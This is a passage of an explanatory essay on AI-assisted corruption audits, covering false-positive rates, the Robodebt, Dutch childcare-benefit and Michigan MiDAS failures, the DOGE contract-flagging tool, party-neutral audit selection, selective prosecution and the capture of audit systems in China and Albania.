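At a 5% false-positive rate, an honest official who signs 20 contracts a year has a 64% chance of at least one flag if the flags are independent. They probably aren't, because a rule that wrongly flags one contract for a remote village school will wrongly flag the next one too. The audit would therefore flag fewer honest officials, but it would flag some of them repeatedly, which would make them look guilty.

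Better software would reduce the problem, but it could flag only about one honest contract in 1,000 if 90% of its flags were to be correct when 1% of contracts are corrupt. To show this before launch, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 contracts they knew to be honest and see no flags.

### Why towns are easier to judge than contracts

In the simulated audits in Brazil, about 86% of the targeted municipalities were corrupt. The share was this high partly because nearly half of all municipalities had a severe violation, and partly because the simulation audited only the 203 riskiest and could ignore every doubtful case.

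Ash and colleagues' model was less accurate than the hypothetical tool above. Based on the published figures, it flagged about 56% of the corrupt budgets and 16% of the clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of budgets were corrupt, only about 3% of flags would be correct.

The same amount of corruption can produce both base rates. If 1% of contracts are corrupt, spread at random, and each town signs 62, about 46% of towns would have at least one corrupt contract. An auditor sent to a random town would often find something. But in a town with one corrupt contract, the other 61 are honest, and the people who signed them may be too. A model that correctly flags a town can therefore still be a poor guide to which officials to accuse.

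### Jingmen's 3,900 flags

Few governments publish enough to work out the precision of a real system. One partial exception is Jingmen, a city in the Chinese province of Hubei. The inspection office of its Communist Party committee built 43 models, which flagged more than 3,900 suspicious records and produced 85 leads, according to the essay by Lü Jingsheng that Cowhig translated. That is about one lead for every 46 flagged records. Lü's essay seems to be the only source for these figures, and no official account has turned up.

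A lead is only a reason to open an inquiry, so the share of flags that ended in a conviction must be smaller still, unless one lead covered many flags. For example, the building company in Wuhan had won 116 repair projects, and software could have flagged each of them even if inspectors opened only one case. Lü also does not say how many of the flags anybody followed up.

Zhejiang turned about 30% of its alerts into leads, Wuhan 25% and Jingmen 2%. The gap probably comes more from what each office counts as an alert or a lead than from the quality of its software. Jingmen's rate is roughly what the formula would give if corruption were rare, but it can't confirm the formula.

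A yield of 2% is tolerable if inspectors check the flags quietly and drop the false ones. But three governments acted on such flags without checking them properly.

### When governments treated flags as findings

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 without machine learning. The welfare department compared the income that people on benefits had declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and treated any amount above what the person had declared as undeclared income, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

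Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared the same data, but its staff picked out about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the person, and asked the employer for details if necessary. Robodebt took on about 867,000 discrepancies from three years, roughly 14 times as many a year. These figures come from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, whose overview appears in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money. So the department moved on to cases with a lower base rate of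 overpayment, and it also removed most of the staff who could have checked which ones were real.

It also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that the tax figure was wrong, sometimes for income from five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of the people it had dealt with.

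The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through Robodebt. The Royal Commission linked the scheme to several suicides. Ministers had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Repayments and compensation have instead cost A$2.4 billion, according to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. That includes a further A$475 million for victims. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that the Federal Court approved this sum in June 2026.

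From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate. It stopped payments to the parents the model selected while it investigated them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model raised the risk scores of people without Dutch nationality. The officials handling a case could not see why it had received its score. Parents had to send more evidence, but the office would not tell them what was missing. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue a case whether or not the accusation was right.

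The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The repayment rules also caused harm, because officials made parents repay everything for mistakes as small as a missing signature. The wrongful recoveries began years before the office started using the model, so a better model under the same rules would still have ruined people.

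Michigan's unemployment agency went furthest in removing staff from decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures did not match. It could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply in time, and many had stopped checking the online account where the questionnaire was sent. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks when the person had not worked. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed its cases and found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong.

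### What carries over to officials

Most of these claimants were poor, and officials are better able to defend themselves. A mayor usually has a salary, a lawyer and office records, and can show why she chose a supplier far more easily than a former waiter can find payslips from five years ago. Claimants also lost money automatically after a fraud finding, whereas removing an official normally requires a court or a disciplinary board.

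But some of the failures did not depend on who the targets were. Robodebt and MiDAS used records collected for another purpose and read more into them than they contained. The same mistake is easy to make with procurement data, as when a clerk in Ukraine entered the price of a whole order as the price of one item. Software also repeats an error everywhere, so a bad rule wrongs every town in the country at once, not just the towns an incompetent auditor visits.

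Each of these systems had to bring in money, so officials who noticed the errors had reason to keep quiet. A government that has announced how many corrupt officials its software will catch is under similar political pressure.

Some harms would be worse for officials than for claimants. A false debt was usually private, but a flag against a mayor is news, and voters may punish her before anyone has looked at the file. The AI may also wrongly flag one party's mayors more often, as the Dutch model did with foreigners.

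### The veterans' contracts

The AI tool that DOGE used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025 came closer to auditing officials, because it judged the contracts they had signed. It looked for waste rather than corruption, and marked contracts as "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the DOGE team, wrote the first version of the tool on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the results and showed them to experts. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in a public database.

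Lavingia used an outdated model that processed only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. He told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care but didn't explain what a hospital needs to provide that care, so it flagged internet service. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that move patients in and out of bed. It had failed to extract any details of that contract and treated the work as administrative. ProPublica found that when DOGE staff revised the instructions in response to past errors, they corrected only cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts.

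A current model would read the whole contract and probably get its value right, but it would still need someone to define "essential", which nobody had done. One-sided corrections would also push a better model to flag too much.

Lavingia says no contract was cancelled without human review and that staff corrected the wrong values. The department says its experts reviewed each decision several times. But staff told ProPublica that before Lavingia arrived they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract on DOGE's lists, and an internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. At least two dozen contracts on the tool's list were cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research.

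Outsiders still can't work out how many of the 2,000 flags were wrong, because they have no reliable list of which flags led to cancellations. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 contracts cancelled for any reason, ProPublica reported, and senators complained that the department's own list was full of errors.

### Which mistake costs more

A government can reduce false flags by raising its tool's threshold for flagging a contract, but the tool will then miss more corruption. For example, a higher threshold might cut the share of honest contracts that the hypothetical tool flags from 5% to 0.5%, and the share of corrupt ones from 90% to 50%.

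| Setting | Correct flags | False flags | Corrupt contracts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 | 4,950 | 100 |
| Strict | 500 | 495 | 500 |

The strict setting flags 4,455 fewer honest contracts but misses 400 more corrupt ones. If each missed contract costs the public €10,000, the strict setting is better only when a false flag does more than about €900 of harm.

That depends on what happens after the flag. If an auditor reviews the file for two hours and closes it, a false flag costs perhaps €100, and the loose setting is clearly better. If the flag freezes a payment, suspends an official or appears on a public website, the harm is far more than €900. A government that wants to catch most corruption therefore has to limit the harm its flags do to innocent people. If it attaches serious consequences to a flag, it should accept missing a lot of corruption.

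The €10,000 figure is a rough guess, and it leaves out deterrence. Catching half of corrupt contracts instead of nine-tenths gives officials less to fear. Missed corruption also has victims, such as pupils whose school budget was stolen, but they seldom learn who harmed them and cannot appeal.

### Do reviewers correct the machine?

The usual safeguard against false flags is human review, and how much it helps depends on how well reviewers clear honest cases. Suppose reviewers keep 90% of the correct flags in the first example and clear 90% of the false ones. That leaves 810 corrupt contracts and 495 honest ones, and precision rises from 15% to 62%. If they clear only half of the false flags, precision rises to just 25%.

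Michigan's fraud cases give a rough idea of how much human review helps. Staff played some part in the decision in about 22,600 further cases, and the agency later found that 44% of those fraud findings were wrong, compared with 85% of the fully automated ones. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, but thousands of innocent claimants were still accused. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of case, so the difference can't be attributed to review alone.

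*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports more reassuring results from three controlled experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants did not follow a prediction more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not, possibly because the childcare scandal had just made them wary.

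This seems to conflict with the research on automation bias described earlier, but reviewers may trust software no more than they trust a colleague and still trust both too much. The participants also didn't have a large backlog of flags to clear by a deadline.

An audit office can test its reviewers. It could add old files to their queue, some that a thorough audit had found clean and some that were proven cases of corruption, and count how many of each the reviewers confirm as suspicious. It could also hide the software's score from half of the reviewers. If those who see the score confirm more of the clean files, they are deferring to it, and the office should have everyone read the file before seeing the score. With 200 planted clean files, the office could easily tell reviewers who clear 90% from reviewers who clear half. The reviewers would have to know that such tests happen, but not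 which files are tests.

### What the safeguards cost

Human investigation before any sanction is the most expensive safeguard. In the first example, spending two hours on each of the 5,850 flags would occupy about seven reviewers for a year. If good reviewers pass on 1,305 cases and each takes ten working days to investigate, the office also needs about 60 investigators. If reviewers clear only half of the false flags, it needs about 150. At €80,000 per employee, review and investigation with good reviewers cost about €5 million a year. The corruption they find would total about €8 million if each of the 810 corrupt contracts involved €10,000. The work is therefore only just worth the cost if the government recovers most of the money, which gives a finance ministry a reason to skip the investigators.

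Ten days may be optimistic. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission took about a year and heard more than 40 witnesses to investigate six people referred to it by the Royal Commission into Robodebt. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared and the other by misleading the Ombudsman investigating the scheme. It cleared the other four. So even a judge-led inquiry's referrals were right, by the anti-corruption commission's standard, in only two of six cases. The anti-corruption commission did not send the two to prosecutors, because their admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

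Keeping flags confidential until they are proven costs little money, and it would protect mayors from losing votes and honest firms from losing public contracts over a false flag. But it also lets a government suppress a true flag. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of flags and the outcome of each, but withhold names until investigators confirm a violation.

Officials also need to know why the software flagged them so that they can respond. A corrupt official can use the same explanation to destroy evidence, so investigators should copy the records before telling him. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how automated decisions work, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit such systems.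 Giving experts access to the rules and algorithms would help corrupt officials less than publishing them in full.

Amnesty International thinks such safeguards are not enough. In June 2026 it argued that AI risk profiling by public authorities is incompatible with human rights law, Computer Weekly reported. The argument is strongest against scoring people by their nationality, income or neighbourhood. It applies less to a rule that compares the price paid for a floor mat with its wholesale price, so an audit office has good reason to flag transactions rather than officials.

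An office can easily publish its tool's precision if investigators follow every flag to the end, since they only have to count how many flags were correct. The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires auditing contracts the tool didn't flag. In the first example, only 100 of the 94,150 unflagged contracts are corrupt, so a random audit of 3,000 of them would find about three. An office would need several years of such audits to get a useful estimate of how many corrupt contracts its tool misses.

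An appeal works best when it is decided before the penalty. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. The equivalent for officials would be to let them keep their pay and post until an independent body has ruled, unless they could tamper with evidence. Redress after the fact is slow. By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had assessed all the applications for redress, more than 69,000, and paid at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. But about 7,400 parents were still contesting the result, and about 9,000 were waiting for a damages committee that can handle about 900 cases a year, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026). The ministry has since set up quicker routes with standard payments.

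Generous redress can compensate the wrong people. Dutch officials assumed that the tax office's record of its letters to parents was incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received one. As a result, the government may have compensated about 20,000 parents in error, according to sources cited by NL Times (2026). At the minimum payment, that would come to €600 million. An audit office can avoid this by logging every flag, the reviewer's reasons and each notice it sends.

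## Can AI audits be aimed at political opponents?

An audit office could act only on correct flags and still be unfair if it pursued the government's opponents and ignored its allies. The ruling party's mayors would learn that they could steal without being punished.

Selective targeting can be deliberate, when someone chooses whose records the software searches or which flags investigators pursue. It can also be statistical, when a model sends more auditors to one party's towns without anyone intending it.

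Software makes it easier to target an opponent deliberately, because searching ten years of one person's records no longer takes a team of auditors weeks. It also makes the targeting harder to detect. An office with far more flags than investigators has to leave most of them uninvestigated, so an ignored flag against an ally looks like any other item in the backlog. Risk scores can even help a government make its allies look clean. Ash and colleagues, who trained the Brazilian model, calculate that auditing only the municipalities with the lowest scores would uncover corruption in 3% of audits, so a government could audit the lowest-scoring towns its allies run and announce that it had found almost nothing.

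Models that select audit targets often rely on old enforcement records. Suppose two parties each run 500 towns, and 20% of each party's towns are corrupt. A previous government audited 200 opposition towns and 50 of its own, so it found 40 corrupt opposition towns and 10 of its own. A model that treats unaudited towns as clean will rate the opposition as four times as corrupt. Hiding the party from the model won't help much if the opposition's towns also differ in region or income.

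Training the model only on audited towns removes the bias in this example, since 20% of the audits on each side found corruption. But that works only if the old government chose which towns to audit in the same way on both sides. If it audited its own mayors only when the evidence was overwhelming, the model would rate the ruling party's towns as riskier.

A party may also govern places where corruption really is more common. Brazil's audit lottery found a relatively high corruption rate among mayors from the right-wing party DEM and a relatively low one among mayors from the left-wing Workers' Party (PT). The model largely reproduced this difference. Because the PT held the presidency from 2003 and DEM was in opposition, extra audits of DEM towns would have looked like persecution even if the model was right.

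### What a lottery prevents

When auditors choose whom to visit by lottery, neither a minister's grudge nor an old pattern of enforcement can affect the choice. Ash and colleagues note that Brazil adopted random selection to make the audits fair. The random audits also show how common corruption is in each party's towns, which let them check their model for partisan errors.

An audit lottery does not protect officials at other points in the process. Brazil's lottery left out the largest cities, so the mayors of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro never faced it. Punishment is also not decided by lottery. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?*, a study of Brazil's state audit courts, found that auditors whom elected officials appointed with few constraints punished politicians less often than career officials did, especially politicians from their own party. Auditors appointed under strict professional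 requirements were also somewhat lenient.

People also have to see that the draw is random. After the 1976 elections, the US Federal Election Commission audited a random 10% of campaigns for the House of Representatives. According to Wood and Grose's *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, it did not tell journalists which seats it had drawn until the audits were finished. About 43% of the audits found violations, and voters may have assumed that the other 57% were under suspicion too. Members of Congress complained about the audits and then defunded them. California's campaign finance regulator draws its audits in public and posts the selections online, which Wood and Grose think protects the reputations of those it picks.

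When a public lottery selects towns for audit, a mayor can't credibly claim that the president chose him. If a model replaces the lottery, he can make that claim credibly, and the audit office would have to disclose how the model works to prove him wrong. An office that uses both methods should publish which towns each one selected, or voters may suspect every audited mayor of corruption.

### Auditing each party at the same rate

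Ash and colleagues propose a rule that keeps most of the benefit of targeting but is neutral between parties. The model still scores every municipality, but the audit office ranks them separately for each party instead of in one national list, and audits the same share from the top of each list.

The invented example below has two parties with 100 towns each and enough auditors for 20 audits. Party A has 60 corrupt towns and party B has 30.

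| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Audits if the office ranks all towns together | 15 | 5 |
| Lowest risk score audited | 80% | 80% |
| Corrupt towns found | 13 | 4 |
| Audits if each party has the same rate | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest risk score audited | 85% | 70% |
| Corrupt towns found | 9 | 8 |

Both policies find 17 corrupt towns, because the towns that drop off the list are only slightly riskier than those that replace them. Similarly, in the Brazilian simulation, about 84% of the party-neutral audits found corruption, compared with 86% without the constraint. With 203 audits a year, that means finding about four fewer corrupt municipalities, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both percentages may be too high, for the reasons given earlier, but that matters less when comparing them.

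The rule moved audits away from the parties DEM and PTB and towards the centrist PMDB. The model had understated the risk in PMDB towns, so the rule partly corrected that mistake.

However, equal audit rates can still mean unequal treatment. In the example, a party A town with a risk of 82% is not audited while a party B town with a risk of 72% is, and the party B mayor could fairly object. Corrupt mayors have a 15% chance of an audit in party A and a 27% chance in party B. Ranking all towns together also gives corrupt mayors unequal chances, 22% in party A and 13% in party B. When the parties' corruption rates differ, no rule based on scores like these can be fair in every sense, so a government has to choose a rule and defend it. The case for equal audit rates is that anyone can check them by counting, without trusting the model.

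Ash and colleagues warn that correcting for party may increase other biases and weaken deterrence in some places. For example, if one party's riskiest towns are all in a poor region, the correction could lead to more audits there. A mayor could reduce his chance of an audit by joining a party with many riskier mayors. The correction also doesn't protect a rebel inside the ruling party, because he can be targeted while his party still gets its normal share of audits.

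### Factions in China

A party-neutral rule is no use in a one-party state, where the rivals are factions. Official records don't list these factions, so researchers have had to infer them.

In *Weapons of the Powerful*, Zhu and Zhang (2016) studied Chinese provinces from 1996 to 2012, before President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. They linked each province's party secretary, its most powerful official, to national leaders with the same birthplace, school or workplace. When a secretary with a strong patron replaced one whose strong patron belonged to a rival faction, prosecutors investigated 13 to 17 more senior officials a year, a rise of 15–20%. Most of the increase came from the third year onwards, probably because a new secretary needs time to gain control of the investigators.

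Investigations did not rise significantly when a strongly backed secretary replaced one without a patron, which supports the factional explanation over the possibility that secretaries with powerful backing are better able to fight corruption. Nor did investigations rise much when the new secretary had already worked in the province and had his own network there. Sharing a birthplace is only a rough sign of loyalty, though, and the officials under investigation may well have been corrupt.

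Lorentzen and Lu's *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018) maps the connections among more than 1,000 officials whom the party named in Xi's campaign between late 2012 and late 2015. Some of the evidence supports the party's claim that it was fighting corruption. More officials were named in cities where firms had complained about corruption in a 2012 survey, although the survey covered only 23 cities. Officials whose promotions seemed undeserved were also more likely to be named. Bo Xilai, widely seen as Xi's main rival, ranked only 49th in the network of accused officials, so the campaign does not seem to have removed everyone around him.

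Other evidence suggests that politics influenced the arrests. Among 322 top provincial leaders, investigators arrested none of those with potential ties to Xi, while ties to the other six members of the party's top committee gave no protection. Lorentzen and Lu conclude that the campaign both fought corruption and consolidated Xi's power. Arrest records can't show whether Xi's associates were more honest than other officials, because a corrupt official whom nobody investigates also has no arrest record.

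*Decline of Factions* describes the campaign as a broad purge in which officials below the top could not reliably tell who was safe. That might be another reason some of them stopped approving land deals.

This history matters for the Chinese software described earlier. According to Zhu and Zhang, local party committees largely control the inspectors' pay and promotion, so a party secretary who wanted to protect an ally could have alerts about that ally left in the backlog. A scholar interviewed in the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026) argues that uneven enforcement in China can be a deliberate strategy rather than a sign of limited capacity. Nobody seems to have tested whether factional ties affect which alerts inspectors pursue.

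### Two American disputes

Selective prosecution also happens in democracies. Zhu and Zhang cite research reporting that the US Justice Department under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Reagan disproportionately targeted officials from Democratic areas. Two disputes since 2025 concern searches of large datasets.

In 2025 Bill Pulte, whom President Trump appointed to run the Federal Housing Finance Agency, accused several officials of mortgage fraud and referred them to the Justice Department. They included New York's attorney general, Letitia James; Senator Adam Schiff; and Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The alleged offences concerned the officials' own mortgages, not misuse of office. But Pulte's agency oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that back most American mortgages, which gave it access to the records of millions of borrowers.

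Fortune (2025) reported that Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had accused Democrats but no Republicans of mortgage fraud. In a letter published by Senator Cortez Masto's office, Senate Democrats alleged that he was using a public agency for partisan attacks, and the Government Accountability Office opened an investigation. Lisa Cook and Letitia James, both of whom he accused, deny wrongdoing. House Democrats say in a document from Representative Min's office that the memo behind the referral of Adam Schiff did not accuse Schiff of fraud.

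Pulte said in his defence that he had searched everyone, and that Fannie Mae had brought in Palantir, a data-analytics company, to look for fraud across all its loans, according to Bloomberg's *Pulte Says Cook Allegation Part of Wide Mortgage-Fraud Crackdown* (2025). There is evidence of a wide crackdown. *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the agency barred 51 people from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac between January and early September 2026, already a record for a calendar year.

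However, no published account seems to show that Palantir's software flagged James, Schiff or Cook. Pulte referred James in April 2025, and Fannie Mae announced its deal with Palantir only at the end of May, according to Inman's *Fannie Mae taps Palantir to detect rampant mortgage fraud* (2025). Pulte also said he had received a tip. Fannie Mae's investigators looked into complaints that senior officials had improperly told staff to open the mortgage files of James and others, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Slashes IG Office That Investigated Him*. If the complaints are right, somebody picked the names before anyone searched the records.

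A grand jury indicted James, but a judge dismissed the case because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, without settling whether she was guilty. Two more grand juries then refused to indict her.

Pulte may not have targeted only Democrats. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) summarises another Journal report that Pulte also examined the mortgages of Todd Blanche, then the second-ranking official in Trump's Justice Department, while the two were clashing over these investigations. That weakens the claim that he selected targets purely by party, but it does not support his account of a neutral search.

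The other dispute concerns Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which states run partly with federal money. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to withhold about $500 million a quarter from Minnesota and held back $259 million, citing fraud, according to Georgetown CCF's *States work to prevent fraud against Medicaid* (2026). Trump said that Vice President JD Vance would look for fraud everywhere but "primarily in those Blue States", meaning Democratic ones. The Lund Report's *Trump says he’s going after Medicaid fraud* (2026) noted that federal data show benefit fraud in states run by both parties. According to AP, Vance also pressed the Justice Department to investigate Minnesota's governor and attorney general, both Democrats, for allegedly failing to stop the fraud.

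Vance replied that the government had chosen states by the number of fraudulently billed services, according to Nextgov's *White House 'war on fraud' to begin with freezing Medicaid payments* (2026). He has a point about Minnesota, where benefit fraud has led to dozens of convictions. A judge denied the state's request for an emergency order restoring the money but found part of its complaint credible, The News-Press reported. Another judge blocked an earlier freeze of $10 billion in payments to five Democratic-run states. By June the crackdown had expanded to unemployment insurance in all fifty states, according to Raw Story's *JD Vance's fraud task force picks new target* (2026).

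Minnesota's convictions show that it had a fraud problem, but not that the government treated it like other states with similar problems. Showing that would require a comparison of fraud rates and penalties in states run by both parties, which the government does not seem to have published. Democrats say the freezes relied on flawed data (Armour, 2026, *Republicans shift to healthcare fraud as costs dominate voter fears*), but there is no sign that AI chose the states.

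### Who is missing from the data

A tool can treat every record identically and still be selective, because some people's records are missing from its database. The Brazilian model uses municipal budgets but not those of federal ministries, so it can rank every mayor but no federal minister. Ukraine's monitoring software had a similar gap with the defence ministry's wartime egg contract. The US government publishes little more than yearly totals for its intelligence agencies' budgets.

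Information gaps are usually largest for the most senior officials. China uses software to monitor local officials in detail but does not publish its leaders' assets. Lorentzen and Lu had to leave military officers out of their study because the Communist Party had published so little about cases against them.

Auditors with security clearance can examine spending that has to stay secret. But if software catches many village clerks and nobody audits the leadership, citizens may reasonably see the system as a weapon. An audit office could publish the share of public spending that its software checks at each level of government, so that people could better judge whether a lack of flags means that the software found no problems or that it checked very little.

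### How an outsider could test for selectivity

The simplest test is to compare how an agency treats people flagged for the same irregularity. Suppose a search of every mortgage in a country flags 100 officials for the same irregularity, 50 from each party, and the agency refers five of them to prosecutors, all from the opposition. If it had picked the five at random, the chance of that would be about 3%. With only three referrals, the chance would be 12%, so the party split in a few prominent cases isn't enough to prove bias.

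Search logs are better evidence in such cases. They show whether someone ran a rule across all the records or typed in a name, and which came first. The logs at Fannie Mae could probably settle much of the argument about Pulte. His agency's inspector general might have examined them, but the agency has cut most of that office's funding. The office also says the agency refused it records in at least three reviews (Taylor and Prentice, 2026, *Exclusive-Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says*). The agency denies this and says the office was too large.

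Where there are hundreds of audits, testers can compare how often they find corruption in each party's towns. If audits find it in 80% of ruling-party towns but only 50% of opposition towns, the office has probably accepted weaker evidence against the opposition. A small gap is weak evidence of bias because it can appear even when both parties are held to the same threshold. In the example with two parties, all towns are ranked together, yet 87% of audits in party A's towns find corruption, compared with 80% in party B's, because party A has more extremely risky towns. Testers should therefore compare the two parties' towns close to the threshold.

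These tests cover only the officials whom the office chose to audit. To find out whether the office overlooked equally corrupt allies, testers need randomly selected audits, which is another reason to keep a lottery. They can also change only the party or region in copies of a real budget and check whether the model's score changes, although this would miss bias that enters through other budget lines.

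Ash and colleagues have published their data and code, so outsiders can repeat their comparison of parties. It is harder to check which flags investigators pursue, because that information is in case files. An office that publishes the number and outcomes of its flags could break the figures down by party and level of government. Checking for bias against small parties would take several years of figures, since at Brazil's audit rate a party with 14 towns would have one audited only about once every two years.

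## Who controls the auditing tool?

The tests for selective targeting work only if an audit office's logs, flags and case files are genuine. Those records may not be genuine if the officials the tool is meant to check have gained control of it, which is called capture. Capture can be harder to notice than selective targeting because a captured tool need not accuse anyone. It may find very little, as a working tool would in an honest government.

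Officials can often control an auditing tool through just one of five things: the data it receives, the labels and thresholds that determine what looks suspicious, the list of flags, the decision to pursue or publish a case, and the power to switch the tool off.

### What capture looks like

Offices under audit can easily influence the tool through its data, because they usually supply it. A ministry might blame technical trouble for withholding its payments file for eight months, or classify a contract that contains no real secrets. Innocent gaps look much the same. Portugal's Court of Auditors has trouble getting some tax data, though nobody suggests that the tax authority is hiding anything. An audit office can at least publish which bodies have delivered their records, how late they were, and how much of their spending the records leave out.

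A minister who wanted to protect his friends could raise the tool's threshold for flagging contracts and defend the change as fairness to honest officials, and he would be partly right. In the earlier example of 100,000 contracts, the strict setting let through 400 more corrupt contracts than the loose one, but it also cut false flags by 90%. Choices about training labels can also be biased for reasons that sound fair. If the office leaves every case under appeal out of the training data, and the ruling party's officials can afford longer appeals, the model will learn less from their cases.

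Somebody can also delete flags after the software produces them. The loose setting flagged 5,850 contracts. If an administrator removed 30 that involved a minister's friends, the total would fall by 0.5%, and readers could not tell from the published figures that any were missing.

Brazil's state audit courts, which review the accounts of mayors and other politicians, show why it matters who decides whether to pursue a case. The state assembly chooses four of each court's seven members and the governor chooses three, two of them from career staff. The courts allocate cases by lot, so Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira (2016) could compare how different members treated similar cases. They found that political appointees were lenient, especially towards their own party, and that the members governors had to pick from career staff were somewhat lenient too. Professional qualifications alone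 therefore don't make reviewers neutral if politicians choose them.

Officials who control an auditor's budget or mandate can stop its work without interfering in individual cases. Members of the US Congress stopped the random audits of their campaigns by defunding them, and Guatemala's president ended the mandate of the commission that had investigated his family.

### China's Zero Trust system

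The best-known story of officials switching off an AI auditor comes from China. In February 2019, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, described Zero Trust, a system the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the Communist Party's discipline inspectors. The system could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. According to the newspaper, it had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom received a warning or another minor punishment. It ran in only about 30 counties and cities, roughly 1% of the country.

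The newspaper reported that several of these places had since shut the system down, naming Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province. An official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his office was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. The claim that most places abandoned the system rests mainly on his remark.

The evidence for capture is weak. The account comes from one newspaper, which relied on unnamed researchers, and the local governments did not answer its questions. Later articles elsewhere mostly repeat it. One researcher suggested that officials were uncomfortable with the technology, but he also said the system was bad at explaining its accusations, which would be a good reason to stop using it.

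Chinese inspectors have since adopted such software widely, including 2,900 models in Zhejiang. The two facts would be consistent if county officials resisted a tool that monitored them and provincial inspectors later ran it instead, but nobody has published evidence of this.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albanian prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella, the government's anti-corruption tool. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a member of his new cabinet and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

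Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). AKSHI also manages the state's databases and IT systems and handles procurement for them (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The agency is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times.

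Diella is not legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the decree that appointed the cabinet did not list the avatar. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). When Rama showed parliament a video of the avatar giving a speech, opposition members protested so loudly that the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. They said the government would use Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses has sued, saying she agreed only to their use in a chatbot for one year. The government denies misusing her likeness.

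On 16 December 2025 investigators moved against eight people, and AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports the allegations by SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime. Prosecutors say the two officials belonged to a criminal group, led by the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, that decided in advance who would win the agency's tenders. They also suspect the group of using threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals. In one instance, they believe, a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death.

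Prosecutors were examining 12 tenders when AKSHI's director was placed under house arrest, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. By August 2026 they had investigated 19, with a combined maximum cost of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The amount stolen, if any, is unknown. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court overturned part of the order.

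French police arrested Beqiraj in late July, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police arrested Agasi a month later. In September the special court put the former head of the state intelligence service under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect her of helping an offender and disclosing secrets, according to Almakos' *Rrjeti i Agasit* (2026).

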